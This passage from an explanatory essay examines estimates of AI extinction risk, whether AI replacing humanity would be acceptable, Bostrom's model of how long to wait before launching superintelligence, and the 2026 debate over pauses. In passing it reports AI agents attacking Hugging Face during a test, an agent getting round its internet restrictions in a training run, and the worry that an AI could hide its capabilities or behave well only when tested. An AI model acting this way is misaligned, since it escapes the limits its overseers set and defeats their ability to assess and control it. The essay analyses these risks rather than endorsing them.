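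Some people inside the companies give much higher figures for much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. They know the technology well, but SMARTmania notes that Irving spoke in an interview series whose makers admit their sample isn't representative.

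Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was also 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. This adds almost no evidence, since the models were probably trained on the surveys.

None of these numbers comes from counting past events, so choosing between 1% and 10% is a matter of judgement. They are still evidence that disaster isn't a fringe concern. If the true figure were 10%, a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be roughly ten times an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash.

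### Would replacement by AI be acceptable?

A few people think it would be fine for AI to take humanity's place. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". The AI researcher Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than fear it.

Their view isn't necessarily cruel. Every generation gives way to another, and most parents are glad if their children turn out wiser and happier than they were. If AI systems had rich experiences, cared for one another and carried on with science and art, a preference for humans might be mere prejudice. Someone who cares about suffering might even prefer successors who had never evolved to feel pain.

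The comparison with children assumes that AI systems have experiences. If they don't, nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Parents also pass on much of what they value, while the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear might fill the world with something no human would care about. Nor do children usually replace their parents by killing them. Even if the successors were wonderful, the people they replaced might reasonably object. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

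The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. If an AI killed everyone, the process would be terrible, because it would cut short more than eight billion lives. If everyone freely decided not to have children, the process might harm nobody, although the result would be the same.

Some philosophers, including Torres, think extinction is bad only because of the harm done in the process. Others think the absence of people would be a further loss. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and their descendants might live good lives for millions of years. A third group thinks the world would be better without people, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

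AI successors matter only on some of these views. Torres thinks they couldn't make up for a violent takeover, and that a peaceful end to humanity could be acceptable without them. For someone who agrees with Parfit, successors with good lives could make up for part of the further loss. But almost everyone on all sides agrees that killing the people now alive would be wrong.

Both senses of "the last generation" could come true together. People might end scarcity, disease and ageing, then gradually stop having children because AI companions and long lives gave them other things to do. Humanity would then die out, even though everyone alive today had received the benefits that optimists promise.

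## Whether to hurry or to wait

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI is going to cure disease and ageing, developing it sooner would save many of the people who would otherwise die before then. But if researchers need more time to make AI safe, rushing could kill everyone.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long it would be worth waiting to build superintelligence. He compares building it to heart surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease, since most people alive today will die within a few decades anyway. Some other writers compare it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play.

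He takes a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to existing people but not the value of creating new people. An impersonal view also counts people who might live in the future, and it gives very different answers.

### Launch now or never

If someone's yearly risk of dying stays at m, they can expect to live another 1/m years. Call the yearly risk m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Never launching gives the average person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching now has a probability x of killing everyone at once, so it gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching gives more if

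$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, and could expect another 1,400 years. If life gets longer but no better, the limit on x is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success raises the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit is 33%. It rises to 67% if those 60 years are also twice as good.

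Bostrom told critics online that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis. The rule only shows when launching raises life expectancy, and it compares launching today with never launching. Hardly anyone has to make that choice, since people could also launch later.

### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of humanity. If a successful launch would save everyone still alive, cutting the risk of universal death by one percentage point would save 82 million people on average, while 62 million would die during a year's wait. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

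Suppose the risk starts at 10%, the median AI researcher's answer in the AI Impacts survey, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk to 9%, which is worth the wait. By this count, waiting is worthwhile for four years, until the risk is about 6.6%, which is still a one-in-fifteen chance that launching would kill everyone. After that, the yearly reduction in risk is too small to make up for the people who would die during another year of waiting.

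The average doesn't show the conflict between old and young. In rich countries, people in their early eighties have about a 6% chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for them only if it cuts the risk from AI by nearly 6 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old gains from the same delay if it cuts the risk by as little as 0.07 points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since an old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers.

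### How long to wait

In the next version of Bostrom's model, safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. The launch date that gives people the most years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is how fast safety work reduces it. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, r is about 0.105. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

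The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming the 10% rate. Each row adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Wait if the risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People count each year of life 3% less for every year they must wait for it | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
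| Life is twice as good after success | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future by 3% a year favours waiting, because most of a 1,400-year life is centuries away and loses nearly all its value. It also lowers the highest acceptable risk under the launch-or-never rule from 97% to 44%. The prospect of a better life after success favours hurrying. Risk aversion favours waiting, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

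Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, there is no point in waiting if safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk. The best wait is 9.4 years if it removes 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it removes 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone. The waits are longest when the risk is very high and progress is slow. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

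A bigger problem is the death rate in the formula. To give the average person 40 more years at a constant risk of dying, Bostrom has to set that risk at 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%. Most people die old, so far fewer would die during a short wait than his model assumes. If we put 0.76% into the formula, the wait for an initial risk of 20% rises from 8 months to 11 years, or about ten if we allow for today's population growing older. An initial risk of 10% would also justify waiting several years, while Bostrom's figures give no wait. His method may be sound, but many of his short waits depend on this simplification.

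### Racing ahead, then stopping

Safety research may go faster once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available from any pause between its arrival and a full launch. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. When AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for nearly four months, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The first 16 months of the pause would cut the remaining risk almost in half.

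The best pause in this scenario is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan for either risk would be to follow Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by building it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years.

The rates are guesses, but the idea behind them has some independent support. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also models when to pause. Stronger AI can make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn late has less time to go out of date as AI changes. In one example, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual when developers use up a 12-month lead on a pause and switch computing power to safety. This makes a late pause look better than an early one, although the comparison leaves out delays in getting new models to researchers.

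The plan has a serious practical weakness. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for 1.3 years without being overtaken. Racing to AGI would presumably make its rivals race too, and could leave even less time for a pause at the end.

A pause before launch also protects people only if the system is harmless until then. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks a simplified model still helps. Amodei claims that everyone in Washington would know if powerful AI had arrived, but Häggström worries that an AI that understood its situation might hide how capable it was. Nobody would then know when to start the pause.

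*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping early for a similar reason. Researchers can't reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so anyone who plans to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. This is a good argument against relying on a late pause alone, but it leaves open how early to stop. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

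Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is and its chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Developers launch within a year or two if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Tests like these would catch a terrible system but not a moderately dangerous one, since an AI with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five. They would be worse than useless if the AI behaved well only because it recognised the test.

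### Would success save everyone?

The 97% limit assumes that superintelligence would certainly make people young again, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If there were only a 10% chance of rejuvenation, and people otherwise lived their usual 40 years, a successful launch would give them 176 years on average, and the limit would still be 77%. At a 1% chance it would be 25%. A life of 1,400 years is so long that even a small chance of it can outweigh a great deal of danger, if one is willing to add up years of life in this way.

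Adding them up ignores who gets the treatment. If one person in ten received it and the others gained nothing, the average would again be 176 years and the limit 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives solely for someone else's benefit. This is a reasonable worry because HIV drugs were slow to reach poor countries, although the delay in access to this treatment might be shorter than a lifetime.

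One reader objected that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives. Most people would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that his simplest model ignores how outcomes are distributed among people, and that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance. That is a reasonable defence of letting technology advance when the risk is small, but it is less convincing for someone who launches a system they expect to kill nearly everyone.

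The model also leaves out fates worse than death. A permanent dictatorship that kept people alive to punish them would count as a success if it cured ageing, unless we gave those years a negative value. Including such outcomes would lower the limit, but it is hard to know by how much.

Better medicine in the meantime would make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. People would then be less likely to die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than they now are during a ten-year wait. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, and critics complained that his main results therefore compare superintelligence with a world in which medicine doesn't improve.

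This matters because less powerful AI might provide some of that medicine. In Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes international limits that would stop companies building AGI and superintelligence but let them keep developing AI tools for medicine, research and business. People could still choose to build more powerful systems later, with strong guarantees of safety. If the tools worked well enough, the choice between hurrying and letting today's old people die would be much less stark. But clinical trials would still take years, and it may be hard to build AI that could speed up biology tenfold without building something close to AGI.

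### What people want, and who decides

A person who maximises expected value would turn down a 10% risk of death for a 1,400-year life only if they thought that life was at most 11% better than their current one. That sounds odd, but Häggström expects the average person to refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, many people either don't much want extra centuries or care about things that aren't in the model.

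Some evidence suggests that people want to go slowly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for this position, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Neither poll shows how people would answer if they thought their parents might die because of the delay.

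Old people value extra time more than others tend to assume. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. That counts against the view that life has little left to offer after 70. But the patients' reluctance to give up time doesn't show that they would gamble all the time they have left.

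Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which Häggström would require from most of humanity. He considers it paternalistic to override people because they are supposedly confused about their own interests, and he rejects doing so, particularly when it might kill everyone.

In an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is more useful to ask which way each person should push. This answers the charge that doing the calculation overrides anybody, but it gives no company the right to act on the result, because nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation.

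Bostrom agreed that people want more than long, good lives for themselves. Caring about their children favours waiting, while caring about their parents favours hurrying. He accepted that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument favoured waiting if that made extinction less likely. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that a future civilisation spread across many galaxies could support a vast number of good lives, so every year of delay loses an enormous amount of potential happiness. But galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of even a billion-year future is 10 million years. Someone who counts all those future lives equally should therefore accept a delay of about 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

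On an impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is the risk that something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. If that risk were 0.1% a year, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. AI might also reduce the other risks, so even this view doesn't always favour waiting.

Most people probably care somewhat about future generations, but less than about people alive today. Even modest concern for them lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. If the end of humanity were ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now living, a year's delay would be worthwhile once it cut the risk by 0.076 percentage points instead of 0.76.

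Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a "deniability clause" that lets him publish a case for speed and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Other critics asked what would have happened if earlier generations had gambled humanity's future on a chance of immortality. Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view on its own, but that it should be considered alongside others. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in thousands of years. That is true, but few politicians would be indifferent to humanity going extinct after everyone alive today had lived a happy life.

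Charles Jones compares extinction with economic growth in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In a simple version of his model, AI makes incomes grow 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

$$v < \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10. For Americans, v is about 6, and it rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra goods.

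If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, v reaches 10 after 40 years. By then incomes would have risen about 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the last, society should stop after about four and a half years, having run about a 4% risk of extinction. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the model can be used to justify either boldness or caution.

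Jones finds that people should accept much more risk from AI if it lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra consumption does. The person-affecting case for haste therefore depends much more on medical gains than on greater wealth. Rich countries already have enough goods to prevent want, and people in poor countries could escape it without superintelligence.

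### The dispute over pace in 2026

Few people in the public debate use these models, but many disagree about the same quantities. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is so high that they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting development, possibly for decades, and argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments to agree.

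On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, a 10% risk that AI kills everyone doesn't by itself justify waiting decades, because the case for waiting also depends on how quickly the risk would fall. At the ordinary death rate of 0.76% a year, about 10% of humanity would die in 13 years, which matches the expected loss from a 10% risk. A long halt makes more sense if safety research is slow but steady, if the risk is far above 10%, or if future people also count.

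Critics of a ban say that each country would gain by breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model of rival superpowers to argue that a moratorium can still be in a state's own interest.

Suppose two rival governments agree to stop racing to build AI. Each thinks winning the race would be twice as good as the present, and that a catastrophe would leave it with nothing. If one stops, the other gains by cheating only if the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, by the same arithmetic as the launch-or-never rule. Above 50%, neither wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other to stop. But a government that expects its rival to race anyway may decide to race too, so an agreement needs inspections as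 well as a shared fear of disaster.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose. If they are right about China, American leaders who hurry to win may be creating the competition they fear.

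Amodei took a middle position in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

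Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong:

- Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could become oppressive.
- A temporary ban could become permanent, and nobody would ever get the cures.

He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because this needs no new authority to enforce and ends when a rival catches up. OpenAI tried something like this in September 2026. After an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

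Such a pause can be long enough to fix a particular fault, but a lead of a few months is too short for the waits of a year or more that even Bostrom's model recommends when the risk is high. Waiting that long would require the leading companies, and probably their governments, to stop together. They would need to agree on how to do it before any of them had a system worth racing to launch.
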